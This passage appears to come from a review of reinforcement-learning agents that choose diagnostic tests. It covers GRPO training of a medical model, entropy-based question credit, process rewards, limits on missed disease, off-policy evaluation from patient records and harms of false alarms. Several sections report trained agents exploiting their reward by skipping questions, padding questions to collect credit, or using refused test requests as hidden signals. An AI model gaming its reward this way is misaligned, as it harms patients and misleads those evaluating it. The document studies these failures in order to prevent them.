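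The researchers trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical language model, with GRPO. They used 300 simulated cases per task and tested the agents on 60 new cases, with 12 attempts at each. The table shows the results for the diagnostic task, where the best policy asks roughly 3.9 questions. An attempt counts as a success if its reward is within 0.03 of the best policy's.

| Training | Mean value | Value on high-risk cases | Moderate cases with at least one success | Questions |
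|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Outcome only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38% | 1.8 |
| Outcome plus information credit | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67% | 2.1 |
| Separate phases, best checkpoint | 0.329 | 0.248 | 63% | 4.4 |
| Separate phases, end of training | 0.304 | 0.158 | 74% | 5.0 |

Training on the outcome alone raised the mean value, but the agent asked fewer questions and did worse on high-risk cases. In one abdominal emergency, it most often committed prematurely, asking a single question and then admitting the patient to hospital, which earned a reward of 0.17. The best policy asks four questions and starts emergency treatment, which earns 0.83.

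The best policy under the same reward asks twice as many questions, so the reward did not favour this shortcut. The way the agent learned is a likelier cause. Dropping a question avoids a 0.03 penalty in every case. A full work-up increases the reward only if the agent asks several of the right questions and then acts on the answers, and it matters most in cases that the agent rarely encounters. GRPO can therefore learn to drop questions much more easily than it can learn to do a full work-up.

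The evidence that the agent became more dangerous is weak. Only two of the 60 diagnostic cases were high-risk, and only one of the three training runs produced an agent that failed a case the untrained model had sometimes solved. The 35 moderate-risk cases provide stronger evidence, and on those, outcome-only training did better than no training, although the runs varied widely. The diagnostic task shows more clearly that the agent asked less while its average score rose.

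The refill task partly supports the concern about high-risk patients. Murphy and Saenz first taught the model with examples of good procedure, then trained it on outcomes. Its mean value rose from 0.318 to 0.431 as the average number of questions it asked fell from 2.8 to 1.3, but its value on seven high-risk cases dropped from 0.195 to 0.032. In the dosing task, however, value on the six cases with a high clot risk rose from 0.396 to 0.627. The researchers attribute this rise to the agent's habit of treating aggressively after very few questions, which suits those patients. They trained only one agent for each comparison.

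### Credit for reducing uncertainty

Murphy and Saenz then added a reward for informative questions. Each question t earns a credit equal to the fall in entropy H, a measure of uncertainty about the patient's condition:

Φ(t) = H(before the answer) − H(after the answer)

R(training) = U(μ, a) − 0.03 × n + λ × ΣΦ(t)

The number λ sets how much the credit counts. A repeated question earns no credit because it leaves the uncertainty unchanged. The researchers used the credit only in training and scored every agent on the original reward, so an agent could not score higher merely by collecting credit.

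In the diagnostic task, the share of moderate cases with at least one success rose from 38% with outcome-only training to 67%. This is the study's strongest result because it comes from 35 cases and three training runs per method. The gain in mean value was smaller, and the ranges of the runs overlapped. The agent still asked only about half as many questions as the best policy.

The researchers call this method credit assignment. In effect, it gives the agent a bonus for being less uncertain when it commits than when it started. When the Φ terms are added up, the intermediate entropies cancel, leaving only the starting entropy minus the final one. GRPO then applies this total to the whole attempt, so the credit does not single out the useful questions.

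This bonus can reward needless questions. In the dosing task, an informative question lowers the entropy by about 0.33. At λ = 0.2, the bonus is 0.066 and the penalty for asking is 0.03, so the agent gains by asking even if no answer could change the treatment. At λ = 0.03, the bonus is only 0.01, less than the penalty.

| Dosing agent | Questions | Mean value |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.76 | −0.022 |
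| Outcome only (λ = 0) | 1.40 | −0.012 |
| λ = 0.03 | 1.24 | −0.010 |
| λ = 0.1 | 2.67 | −0.036 |
| λ = 0.2 | 4.10 | −0.091 |

The best policy asks about 2.8 questions. With λ = 0.1 the agent asked nearly that many, yet it scored worse than agents that asked half as many, so it was probably asking the wrong ones or using the answers poorly. The best policy also beats the best fixed treatment by only 0.075, so the task left little room for improvement.

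As noted earlier for prenatal ultrasound, entropy has the drawback of counting all uncertainty equally, whether or not it affects treatment. Murphy and Saenz suggest instead rewarding the agent for asking questions whose answers are likely to change the best action. This reward would be closer to the value of information, but it would still depend on the utilities being right.

### Gathering first, committing second

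An agent that learns to ask questions and to commit to an action from the same score must balance the two, because each further question may improve the decision but always carries a penalty. Murphy and Saenz tried training the two skills separately. In the gathering phase, the agent can only ask questions, and its reward depends on whether the answers are enough to identify the patient's condition. In the committing phase, it sees only those answers, and its reward is the utility of the action it chooses. One model learns both phases through separate updates.

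At its best point in training, this agent had the highest value on the two high-risk cases. But the researchers chose that point using the test cases, and the advantage had disappeared by the end of training. The agent asked more questions than the best policy needs, both at its best point (4.4) and at the end (5.0). At its best point, it had at least one success on 4% of benign cases, compared with 48% for the untrained model. The method thus replaced premature commitment with over-testing, mostly in benign cases.

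### Gaps left by biased examples

A model's initial supervised training examples may include few emergencies. To simulate this, Murphy and Saenz removed 70% of the high-risk examples from the diagnostic training set. The model looked good on average, with a mean value of 0.337 on 200 new cases, but scored −0.285 on the 14 high-risk ones. It still succeeded on each of the 14 at least once in 12 attempts, so reinforcement learning had some successes to build on.

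Neither method fixed the gap. Training with information credit raised the high-risk value to 0.092, but the agent succeeded at least once on only two of the 14 cases. With separate phases, the value rose only to 0.040, and the agent succeeded at least once on five cases. With both methods, the agent avoided the worst outcomes more often, but it followed the best procedure less often and its mean value over all cases fell.

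When the researchers removed every high-risk example, the model never chose emergency treatment. GRPO can reinforce only the actions an agent tries, so this model had no successful emergency choices to learn from. Adding the missing cases to the supervised examples is a more direct remedy than relying on reinforcement learning to discover them.

These experiments used one small model, simulated patients with fixed yes-or-no findings, and utilities that no clinician had validated. They show how training can go wrong, but not how often it would go wrong with a larger model or real patients.

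### What the costs usually omit

In most of the systems described so far, the reward subtracts either a test's price or a fixed amount per question, so the agent learns to ignore delays, physical risks and the patient's preferences. For the man with chest pain, a repeat troponin test is cheap but may keep him in the emergency department for hours. A coronary CT scan could give an answer sooner, but it exposes him to radiation and contrast dye. He might accept a small risk to go home, or he might want every test available.

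Wu and Rus are unusually explicit that their index does not measure radiation, harm or what patients value. It sets a penalty of 6 for an ultrasound, 12 for a CT scan and 20 for an MRI. The CT scan therefore has a lower penalty than the MRI, although only the CT scan uses ionising radiation.

False alarms also create costs later on. *Pandora's Regret* (2026), which proposes a way to score sequential searches, adds the expected cost of following up false positives to each test's own cost:

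effective cost = c + f × C

Here c is the cost of the test, f is its false-positive rate, and C is the cost of the follow-up. A test that costs 1 and has a false-positive rate of 20% has an effective cost of 3 if each follow-up costs 10. The paper also allows for the harm of treatment and of untreated disease, but in its model these do not affect the best order of tests unless they depend on the time to diagnosis. The harm of an untreated heart attack does depend on that time, because delay causes much of it.

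Foo and Chang (2026), in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, define a test's cost to include time, discomfort and resources. In four sets of past patient data, waiting for the full information was sometimes justified, but sometimes acting early was better even though a later model predicted more accurately. The definition is sensible, but someone still has to put discomfort and a wrong diagnosis on the same scale.

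### Who should set the exchange rate?

At present the developer usually sets these values, often for convenience, as with the scaling of test prices in LA-CDM described earlier. Such choices can decide which system looks best. Wu and Rus set a penalty of 10 for handing a patient over undiagnosed, and at that value their stopping rule scores better than the agent's own. If the penalty were above about 22, the agent's own rule would score better, despite making many more errors.

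Few people can say how many dollars or points a missed disease is worth. It is easier to ask a doctor at what probability they would treat. Foo and Chang give the link between the two:

treatment threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed disease)

In the two-test example, lowering the penalty for a missed disease to 20 raises the treatment threshold from 9.1% to 33%. A doctor might see nothing wrong with a penalty of 20, but would probably object to leaving a patient untreated with a 30% chance of a heart attack.

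This check covers only the balance between the two errors. To set the balance between errors and tests, a developer can show clinicians and patients what each setting would do, as in the table of missed cases and false alarms above. Hospitals and insurers have a reasonable claim to decide how much money to spend, but patients bear the pain, the radiation and the missed disease, so their preferences should count for more on those harms. Because those preferences differ, a single rate fixed during training will be wrong for some people. Murphy and Saenz suggest training policies that take the objective as an input, which would let the balance vary between patients.

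### Rewards for individual steps

A process reward scores the steps of a work-up as well as its outcome. *PCQC* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses one that identifies the useful questions. At each point in a simulated consultation, the agent proposes four questions. A second language model, which has the full case, answers all four, and a third estimates the probability of the correct diagnosis after each answer. A question earns credit if its probability is above the average for the four, even if the agent never goes on to ask it.

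The agent averaged 63.1% accuracy over four benchmarks, compared with 58.7% for outcome-only GRPO, and asked 1.5 questions per case instead of 2.3. On one benchmark, the gain in accuracy was only 0.2 points. Outcome-only training increased the number of questions from about 1.5 to 2.3 per case, the opposite of what happened in Murphy and Saenz's diagnostic task. The outcome-only reward did not penalize questions, which probably explains much of the difference.

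*CDPR* also gives credit to individual steps, but for ordering examinations. Its 4-billion-parameter model averaged 47.4% accuracy on three data sets, while the 14-billion-parameter DiagAgent averaged 42.1%. The CDPR model also had the lowest average examination cost of the systems compared.

An agent can learn to pursue a process reward for its own sake, as the dosing agent did when λ was too high. Hsu and colleagues limit this risk by capping the reward for useful tests so that it cannot outweigh the reward for the diagnosis. *TrustMed-RL* has a similar safeguard, since it uses evidence only to scale the credit for the diagnosis. Even so, about one in eight of its agent's correct diagnoses rested on less than half of the available test evidence, and requiring at least half for a success lowers the agent's accuracy from 37.1% to 32.5%.

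Process rewards are best suited to correcting shortcuts, where the agent fails to learn a policy that its reward already favours. They do not specify how bad it is to miss a disease. For example, Li and colleagues' scorer gives equal credit for identifying harmless and fatal conditions.

### Limits on missed disease

A developer can instead set a limit and let the agent minimise its other costs within it. In the two-test example, suppose the policy may miss at most 5% of patients with the disease. Of the policies that meet this limit, B alone has the lowest other costs, and it is also the best policy for any miss cost between 140 and 434. The limit can therefore replace the miss cost. A hospital can more easily debate whether missing one patient in 20 is acceptable than whether a miss is 14 or 43 times as bad as a false alarm.

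The same approach works for spending. *Cost-optimal Sequential Testing via Doubly Robust Q-learning* (2026) recommends setting an average test budget on clinical grounds, partly because a budget in dollars is easier to interpret than a penalty. But a spending limit alone would still permit the policy that orders no tests.

In a medical example with two possible diseases, *Constrained Active Classification Using Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) found that adding a safety constraint lowered the highest achievable probability of reaching a diagnosis. Under such a constraint, the agent may need to refer some patients to a doctor without a diagnosis, which is often the right result.

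Wu and Rus set two limits for their stopping rule. At most 25% of its diagnoses may be wrong, and it must diagnose at least 70% of patients. Without the second limit, the rule could meet the first by handing over almost every patient undiagnosed. Their method fixes the policy in advance, then checks both limits with exact statistical tests on new patients. Wu and Rus had already seen the data from the patients in their own study, so their results are only exploratory.

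On those patients, the rule met both limits overall but not for every disease. It was wrong in 3 of the 85 appendicitis cases it diagnosed, 9 of 27 pancreatitis cases and 9 of 18 diverticulitis cases. A limit on the average permits this, because good results in a common disease can offset poor results in a rarer one. A limit meant to protect patients with a dangerous disease has to apply to that disease separately.

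Checking such a limit takes many patients. Even if an agent missed no one, a hospital would need 59 patients with the disease to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate was below 5%. The diagnostic simulation had two high-risk cases, far too few to support that claim.

*Doctor-R1* (2025) builds a kind of limit into the reward. It scores each turn of a consultation on eight qualities, including accuracy and empathy. If the safety score falls below a set threshold, the turn receives the maximum penalty regardless of its other scores, so empathy cannot compensate for a dangerous step. The penalty discourages unsafe turns but does not guarantee a maximum rate of them, and it protects patients only from dangers that the safety score detects.

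### Shaping the sequence of tests

A third approach guides the whole sequence of tests toward informative ones. In *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) first train a diagnostic model on complete patient records and then freeze it. For each test available at a given step, they measure how much its recorded result raises the model's log-probability of the correct disease. They convert these gains into target probabilities, higher for more helpful tests, and train a second model to match them. When in use, the second model does not receive the correct disease or any unrevealed results.

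On the four abdominal diseases in MIMIC-CDM, this guidance raised accuracy from 87.9% to 93.0%, averaged over five runs. In one case, the unguided version stopped after the laboratory tests and wrongly diagnosed an inflamed gallbladder. The guided version went on to imaging and a physical examination and got the diagnosis right. But choosing tests at random gave 85.4%, so most of the accuracy came from the diagnostic model. Random choice was slightly better for diverticulitis (90.9% against 88.4%).

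The agent chooses only among physical examination, laboratory tests and imaging, so the study does not show whether the method could choose between an ultrasound and a CT scan. The target probabilities also don't reflect a test's price or burden, or how dangerous the disease is. The method can discourage an agent from ordering an uninformative sequence of tests, but a developer would still have to account for the harm of a missed disease.

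## Can past patient records show how a new policy would perform?

A developer must find out how a trained policy would perform with real patients, and stored records are the easiest place to look. But those records hold results only for the tests that doctors ordered, and a new policy would order others.

Off-policy evaluation tries to use data collected under one policy to estimate how a new one would perform. Here, the data come from the past ordering policy, which is how clinicians ordered tests at the time. If a man with chest pain never had a CT scan, similar patients may have had one. Whether their results can be used to estimate what his would have shown depends on why they had the scan and he did not.

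### Three assumptions about one work-up

*Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-Varying Feature Settings* (von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues, 2023) explains the problem with a simplified case. A doctor orders a $100 troponin test for a patient with chest pain, looks at the result, and then orders coronary angiography, an invasive procedure that images the heart's arteries. The doctor then makes a diagnosis, and a wrong one carries a further cost. The aim is to estimate what the average cost of tests and wrong diagnoses would have been if an agent had made the choices instead.

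The first assumption, mentioned earlier, is that a test has no direct effect on the patient. A troponin test nearly satisfies it, but angiography can cause bleeding, infection or low blood pressure. The record then cannot show what later measurements would have been without the procedure.

The second is no unobserved confounding, meaning that doctors chose tests using only information in the records. Suppose a doctor notices a patient is grey and sweating, orders angiography for that reason, and never writes it down. This patient was sicker than others with the same troponin value, but looks the same in the records. An analyst who relied on such patients would overestimate how often angiography finds a blocked artery.

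The third condition, positivity, requires the records to include enough patients who received the tests the new policy would order. If a hospital never sends patients with a normal troponin to angiography, its records cannot show what angiography would find in those patients. Von Kleist and colleagues note that medical data often fail to meet this condition because professionals tend to make similar decisions.

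A companion paper, *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Static Feature Settings* (von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues, 2023), lists several other assumptions that get less attention, including that every order is carried out and that one patient's tests do not affect another's. Both can fail in a hospital, where patients refuse tests or miss appointments and a surge of requests can overwhelm the staff.

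### Which methods are valid when

If the records contain the doctors' reasons for ordering or skipping tests, but the tests may affect the patient's health, the valid approach is offline reinforcement learning, which works from stored data alone. Its simplest form uses only the records in which doctors made the same choices as the new policy. The outcomes in those records already include any direct effects of the tests, such as bleeding from angiography, so these effects do not bias the estimate.

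If tests do not change the patient but the records omit some of the doctors' reasons for ordering them, analysts can use missing-data methods, which treat a test that nobody ordered as a blank in a table. The blank has a true value because the test would not have changed the patient. Analysts try to recover the distribution of the full table, and can then run any agent on it as they would in a simulator.

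This approach can handle confounding from a blood result that influenced the doctor but is missing from the patient's record, as long as other patients' records include results from that test. Confounding remains a problem when the doctor reacted to something that no record contains, such as how pale the patient looked. The method also needs complete records from every kind of patient.

For cases where both assumptions hold, von Kleist and colleagues propose a method called semi-offline reinforcement learning. It hides the test results in a patient's record and lets the agent request any of them, in any order. It blocks requests for tests the doctor didn't order, then corrects for the blocking. A record with an ECG, a troponin test and a CT scan can therefore help evaluate a policy that orders only the scan.

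| Tests leave the patient unchanged | Records contain the doctors' reasons | Valid approach | Records that weighting can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Offline reinforcement learning | Those that match the new policy's choices |
| Yes | Not all | Missing-data methods | Complete ones |
| Yes | Yes | Semi-offline, or either of the above | Those with at least the tests the policy wants |
| No | No | None | None |

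In the last row, the records cannot show how the new policy would perform, no matter how many there are. Angiography could easily belong in this row, because it can injure patients and doctors may order it for reasons they never record.

The order of the tests matters too. Many data sets record which tests a patient had but not their order. Von Kleist and colleagues point out that offline reinforcement learning cannot be applied to such data, although some researchers have applied it anyway. One group assumed that the tests came in a random order, which gives an unbiased answer only if the choice of tests was unrelated to the patient's results.

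### Weighting the records

The most direct estimator is inverse probability weighting. It gives more weight to a record if doctors were unlikely to make the choices in it:

estimate = (1 ÷ n) × Σ ρ × C

ρ = product over steps t of [π_new(a_t | h_t) ÷ π_past(a_t | h_t)]

Here n is the number of records, and C is the cost of the diagnosis the agent would make from the results in a record. a_t is the order at step t, and h_t is everything recorded before it. π_new is the probability that the new policy would place that order, and π_past is the probability that the doctors would. The same formula works for the cost of the tests.

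If the new policy always makes the same choice in the same situation, ρ is zero for every record that departs from the policy's choices. If a record matches those choices and doctors had a one-in-four chance of making them, it gets a weight of 4, because it also represents three similar patients whose doctors chose differently. Analysts rarely know π_past, so they estimate it from the records, and a poor estimate produces wrong weights.

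A second approach is to train a model that predicts the cost of following the new policy for each patient. A doubly robust estimator combines the two. For a single choice, it is:

estimate = average of [Q + ρ × (C − Q)]

Q is the model's prediction. Suppose the predictions average 3.20, and the actual costs in the matching records exceed the predicted costs by a weighted average of 0.48. The estimate is then 3.20 + 0.48 = 3.68. If the weights are right, the second term (0.48 here) measures the model's average error and removes it. If the model is right, the second term averages zero even when the weights are wrong. The estimate therefore approaches the true value as long as either the weights or the model is right. The version for a sequence of tests makes a similar correction at each step.

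Double robustness protects against a badly fitted model, but it does not help if doctors used information that nobody recorded, or if no similar patient ever received the test.

### How quickly the usable records run out

Suppose a new policy makes four choices in a row, and each time the doctors made the same choice with probability 0.3. The share of records that match the policy throughout is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or about 81 out of 10,000. Each of those 81 records gets a weight of 1/0.0081, or about 123.

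If the agent would misdiagnose 8 of these 81 patients, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 5% to 18%. The rate of missed disease is even harder to estimate, because if a tenth of the patients have the disease, only about eight of the 81 do. To show a miss rate below 5%, a hospital needs 59 patients with the disease, which would take roughly 73,000 records.

Unequal weights reduce the information further. Analysts measure this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 81 equal weights, it is 81. If one record has ten times the weight of each of the other 80, it falls to 45.

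The semi-offline method can use more records, because a record counts if the doctor ordered at least the tests the policy would order. If that happens with probability 0.6 at each step, about 1,300 of the 10,000 records are usable. Von Kleist and colleagues cite a study of HIV monitoring in which a related estimator used data 50 times as efficiently as the standard one. The advantage shrinks for policies that order many tests. For a policy that orders every test, all three weighting methods use only complete records and give the same estimate.

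### Three shortcuts that mislead

Earlier studies of test-ordering agents often handled missing results more simply. Von Kleist and colleagues identify three shortcuts that generally give biased answers: filling in missing results with averages, using only complete records, and preventing the agent from ordering tests whose results are missing from the record.

The two-test example shows how large the errors can be. Suppose doctors gave everyone test A, then ordered test B for 90% of patients with a positive A and 10% of those with a negative A. Of 1,000 patients, 316 have both results, and later follow-up established who had the disease. An analyst wants to compare giving everyone only test B with giving everyone test A, then B only if A is positive.

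| Method of evaluation | A, then B only if A is positive | B alone | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| True expected cost | 3.30 | 3.68 | A first |
| Fill in the average | 4.15 | 5.26 | A first |
| Complete records only | 5.01 | 4.45 | B alone |
| Refuse absent tests | 3.35 | 3.20 | B alone |

Filling in missing test results with the average can make a test look much less useful than it is. Among patients who had test B, 26% were positive. If an analyst enters 0.26 for the 684 patients with no result, an agent that treats 0.26 as negative misses all 18 of them who have the disease. Predicting each missing result from the patient's other results is better but has a similar flaw, because the prediction is still an average. A diagnosis often depends on whether a value crosses a cut-off, and an average does not show how often that happens.

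Multiple imputation avoids this by drawing several plausible values for each blank. But if the values are drawn using the patient's diagnosis, they can reveal it to the agent and make the agent look too accurate. If the diagnosis is left out, the method assumes that the missing test adds no information about the diagnosis beyond the results already known, even though the evaluation is meant to find out whether it does. The imputer in SM-DDPO may have a related problem, because it learned to fill gaps from the results of tests that doctors had a reason to order.

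An analyst who used only the 316 complete records would choose the wrong policy. These records come mostly from patients who tested positive on A, so 26% of the patients in them have the disease, compared with 10% of all patients. In this sicker group, B is nearly always worth ordering and starting with A saves little. Using only complete records is safe if the missing results are missing purely by chance, which is rarely true in a hospital.

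**Refusing absent tests.** The environment can refuse a request for B if the record has no result. Only 2.6% of patients whose test is refused have the disease, because most had a negative A. An agent trained in this environment can learn to call a patient healthy after any refusal. In effect, the doctor's decision not to order B gives the agent the result of A without ordering it. Ordering B alone then appears to cost 3.20, less than any real policy could achieve. In a clinic, where the agent would get a result each time it ordered B, the cost would be 3.68. LA-CDM, which trained on records where some tests were unavailable, may have learned to use refusals in this way.

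Weighting gives the right answer for both policies on average. To evaluate B alone, the analyst hides the result of A from the agent and uses the 316 records with both tests. Patients with a positive A get a weight of 1.11, and those with a negative A get 10. Only about one of the 73 patients with a negative A has the disease. If B detects it in that patient, the estimated cost is about 3.63; if B misses it, about 4.63. An unbiased method can therefore pick the wrong policy when a few patients have large weights.

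### Five experiments with known answers

Von Kleist and colleagues tested the methods on synthetic patients. They knew every result before hiding some, so they could compare each estimate with the truth. They kept 40,000 of the 100,000 patients in each experiment for evaluation. The agents could order two sets of measurements at each of three time steps. Each order cost 1 and a wrong diagnosis cost 12. One agent ordered each set with 50% probability, another always ordered everything, and a third learned its policy with PPO.

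| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Complete records | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, so all assumptions hold | 11.71% | Weighted and doubly robust estimates close to the truth, all three shortcuts biased |
| 2 | Very few complete records | 0.007% | All weighting methods fail for the agent that orders everything |
| 3 | Doctors always ordered one of the sets | 7.09% | Offline weighting fails for two agents, other weighting methods accurate |
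| 4 | Doctors reacted to values missing from the records | 9.63% | Weighting methods still fairly accurate |
| 5 | Tests changed later measurements | 11.71% | Only offline weighting close to the truth |

In the first experiment, the semi-offline weights needed the fewest records to give a good estimate for the agent that ordered tests at random. They had no advantage for the agent that ordered every test, as the theory predicts. The doubly robust estimate stayed close to the truth when the researchers deliberately misspecified either the weights or the cost model.

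The second experiment shows how positivity can fail even in a large data set. Doctors ordered each costly set with a probability of only 20% at each step, so a complete record required six unlikely orders in a row. Only about three of the 40,000 evaluation patients (0.007%) had complete records, which leaves almost no data for evaluating a policy that orders everything. The offline and semi-offline estimates were less affected for the agent that ordered half the tests.

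The third experiment resembles a hospital where every patient gets the same blood panel. Offline weighting cannot evaluate a policy that sometimes skips the panel, because no doctor ever skipped it. The semi-offline method can evaluate such a policy by hiding the recorded result from it whenever it skips the panel.

The fourth result does not show that confounding is harmless. The semi-offline method has no guarantee in that setting, and von Kleist and colleagues warn that real violations could do more harm than this one did. The hidden values were also ordinary measurements found in other records, rather than unrecorded impressions.

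All five experiments were easier than a hospital in other ways. They used only a few measurements, and the model for the doctors' choices had the correct mathematical form. Even so, the confidence intervals were too narrow, because the researchers did not refit their models for each resampled data set. The experiments give strong evidence that the shortcuts can fail and that each method depends on its assumptions, but they do not show how accurate the better methods would be on real records.

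### When the diagnosis also depends on testing

Von Kleist and colleagues assume that the true diagnosis is known for every patient, but doctors often establish it only for patients they test. If the man with chest pain goes home without imaging, his record may never show whether he had a narrowed artery.

Statisticians call the resulting error verification bias. Suppose doctors in the two-test example had confirmed the diagnosis only in the 316 patients who had both tests. Of the 82 with confirmed disease, 81 had a positive A, so A's sensitivity would appear to be 99% instead of 90%. Its specificity would appear to be 31% instead of 80%. An agent trained on these figures would rely far too heavily on a negative A result to rule out disease.

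*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) studies this problem in programs that use an ECG to predict acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks. Testing depends on both the ECG and other clinical information, so patients with a confirmed diagnosis are not a random sample of those with similar ECGs. The paper cites earlier work in which evaluating a model only on confirmed cases gave a substantially wrong estimate of its performance in its intended population.

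If doctors acted on information missing from the records, an analyst may still be able to give a range for the new policy's performance. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) takes this approach, and gives a single figure only under assumptions much like no unobserved confounding and positivity. The range can be very wide. With no assumption about the 684 unconfirmed patients, the policy that starts with A could miss from 5 to 689 patients out of 1,000. To narrow the range, the analyst must justify a limit on how much sicker or healthier the unconfirmed patients could be.

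### Tests that doctors rarely ordered

Even when all the assumptions hold, a rarely ordered test can look less useful than it is. Kobayashi and colleagues studied this problem with tabular foundation models, which are networks trained on many tables that can make predictions for a new table without further training. The researchers judge a policy by how much uncertainty about the diagnosis remains after its tests, minus the tests' cost.

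Kobayashi and colleagues separate two kinds of uncertainty:

total uncertainty = uncertainty that remains even with unlimited records + uncertainty due to having few records

Uncertainty about a diagnosis after a test includes uncertainty that would remain even with ample records and uncertainty that comes from having too few. Only the first reflects the value of the test. Suppose few patients have had a spinal-fluid test for Alzheimer's disease. The records don't show whether a particular result means a 10% or a 90% chance of the disease, so the model gives the two equal weight. Its average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. If the true probability were known, whether 10% or 90%, the entropy would be only 0.47 bits. The other 0.53 bits come from the lack of records. An analyst who used the total would wrongly conclude that, after this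 result, the patient is as likely to have the disease as not.

To correct this, the researchers draw many versions of the prediction that are compatible with the records, calculate the entropy of each and average the results. On synthetic data, this reduced the bias and ranked policies more accurately, with the largest gains when many results were missing. On intensive-care data for predicting sepsis, it also reduced the bias but did not improve the ranking. The researchers think the corrections were too imprecise, given the differences between policies, to improve it.

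The method still relies on the usual assumptions. In the sepsis analysis, the researchers assumed that test orders depended only on demographics and vital signs. This is doubtful in intensive care, where doctors also respond to earlier laboratory results and to how the patient looks. *Learning-To-Measure* shows that the same assumptions apply when an agent is trained on incomplete records.

### Measurements that nobody took

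If no patient ever had a certain measurement, weighting cannot help. Zhang (2026), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols*, finds that the other data often cannot show how useful the measurement would have been, even with an unlimited number of records.

In Zhang's simplest example, a quantity varies over four time points. The records contain its value at the first point and its average over all four. A proposed protocol would instead measure it at the second and third points and use those values to predict the average.

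Zhang constructs two possible worlds that produce identical records but differ in how strongly neighbouring values are correlated. If the correlation is 0.50, the two new measurements partly repeat each other and explain 68% of the variation in the average. If it is 0.24, they explain 83%. No one can determine from the existing records which world is real.

A few well-chosen measurements can answer the question. In this example, adding the value at the second point is enough if correlations depend only on the time between measurements. To compare many possible protocols, Zhang suggests measuring a small group of people densely and combining their data with a large routine data set. In one simulation with 568 protocols, the largest error in any protocol's estimated value fell from 0.23 with 25 densely measured people to 0.04 with 1,000.

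Zhang also analysed real recordings that experts had fully annotated. In 84 long heart recordings, the task was to predict the share of time a patient spent in atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Observing about one hour of a day-long recording in a single block explained 70% of the variation, while spreading the same amount over four periods explained 97%. The differences were less consistent in 197 sleep recordings, where measurement times selected by an algorithm for predicting dream sleep did no better than evenly spaced ones. Dense data can therefore help researchers choose between broad strategies before they can help fine-tune them.

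These results concern fixed schedules, and the theory assumes that the underlying values follow a normal distribution, but the basic point applies equally to test-ordering agents. If a hospital never repeats the troponin test after two hours, collecting more of its records will not show what the second test is worth. The hospital could run extra troponin tests on blood it has already drawn for other reasons, but it could hardly justify angiography in low-risk patients just to fill gaps in its data.

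### What an honest retrospective study should report

A large data set can make a weak result look convincing. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated learned policies for choosing clot-preventing drugs after a stroke, using a registry of 129,000 patients. Standard methods showed a small improvement over doctors that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). Adding an intermediate reward made the improvement look much stronger (p = 0.0002), but the paper attributes the apparent gains to confounding.

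The weights revealed a problem that did not show up in the significance tests. Their effective sample size was only 0.21% of the nominal one, 1/48 of the study's minimum for using them. Values from the trained Q-functions were also 5 to 131 times as large as those from a separate evaluation method. The study looked at treatment decisions, but doctors also order tests for reasons that records omit.

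A study that evaluates a test-ordering policy on past records should therefore report at least the following:

- For each important test, whether it could change the patient, and which of the doctors' likely reasons for ordering it are missing from the data. Clinicians who worked under the old policy are best placed to answer this.
- How many records match the new policy's choices, and the effective sample size, both overall and for each dangerous disease. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), which is not about medicine, supports using the effective sample size to judge in advance which estimates are at risk.
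- What happened when the agent requested a test that the record did not contain, and how the analysis corrected for it.
- How doctors established the diagnosis, and in which patients they never did.
- Which patients the researchers used to train the policy, fit the weights and estimate performance. A policy looks better than it is if the same patients serve for both training and evaluation.
- Results from several estimators that rely on different assumptions, with intervals that include the uncertainty in the fitted models.

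*Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026) describes a way to check for confounding using routine data. The analyst uses the model's inputs to predict whether a patient received a test, then adds other signs of the disease to see if the prediction improves. If it does, doctors were probably responding to something the model leaves out. A lack of improvement is only weak evidence against confounding, because the analyst can check only recorded signs.

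Few reports of savings from test-ordering agents include this information. For example, Cheng and colleagues estimated a cut in intensive-care laboratory orders in a study that von Kleist and colleagues place in the offline group. The estimate is valid only if the records contained the doctors' reasons for their testing decisions and enough patients whose tests matched the new policy. When a plausible amount of confounding could turn a reported benefit into a harm, the records cannot show whether the policy is better than the doctors, and a prospective study is needed.

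## How could a learned test-ordering policy harm patients?

A test-ordering policy can harm patients even if its reward is sensible and its performance was estimated soundly from past records. The reward and the estimate usually cover only one patient at a time, up to the diagnosis. They can therefore leave out harms such as a biopsy after a false alarm, a longer wait for scans because the agent orders so many, or a doctor no longer checking the agent's suggestions. Few of these agents have guided the care of real patients, so most of the evidence about such harms comes from ordinary medical testing and other kinds of clinical AI.

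### False alarms and what follows them

Some tests injure patients directly. *Independent Predictors Associated with Patient Refusal of Invasive Diagnostic Procedures* reports outcomes for people with suspicious lung scans. Of those who had a needle biopsy through the chest wall, three (9.4%) had a collapsed lung. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 25%. Of those who had surgery, 6.8% had complications. No one died from a procedure.

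A harmless test can also lead to harm through a false alarm. Suppose an agent orders a blood test with 95% specificity for 1,000 patients, 10 of whom have the disease. Of the other 990, 5% test positive, which makes about 50 false alarms. Even if the test detects all 10 cases, about five out of six patients with a positive result do not have the disease.

The number of those 50 people who would have an invasive procedure depends on the test. *Performance and safety of a multi-cancer early detection test* reports on PATHFINDER 2, a study of a blood test for many cancers. Of 290 people who had a diagnostic work-up after a positive result, 213 (73%) had at least one invasive procedure. At that rate, about 37 of the 50 would have one, though this is probably an overestimate because the 290 included people who had cancer. *Age-Based Screening for Lung Cancer Surveillance in the US* estimates 260,000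 invasive procedures for every 3.3 million false positives from lung screening, or about 4 for every 50.

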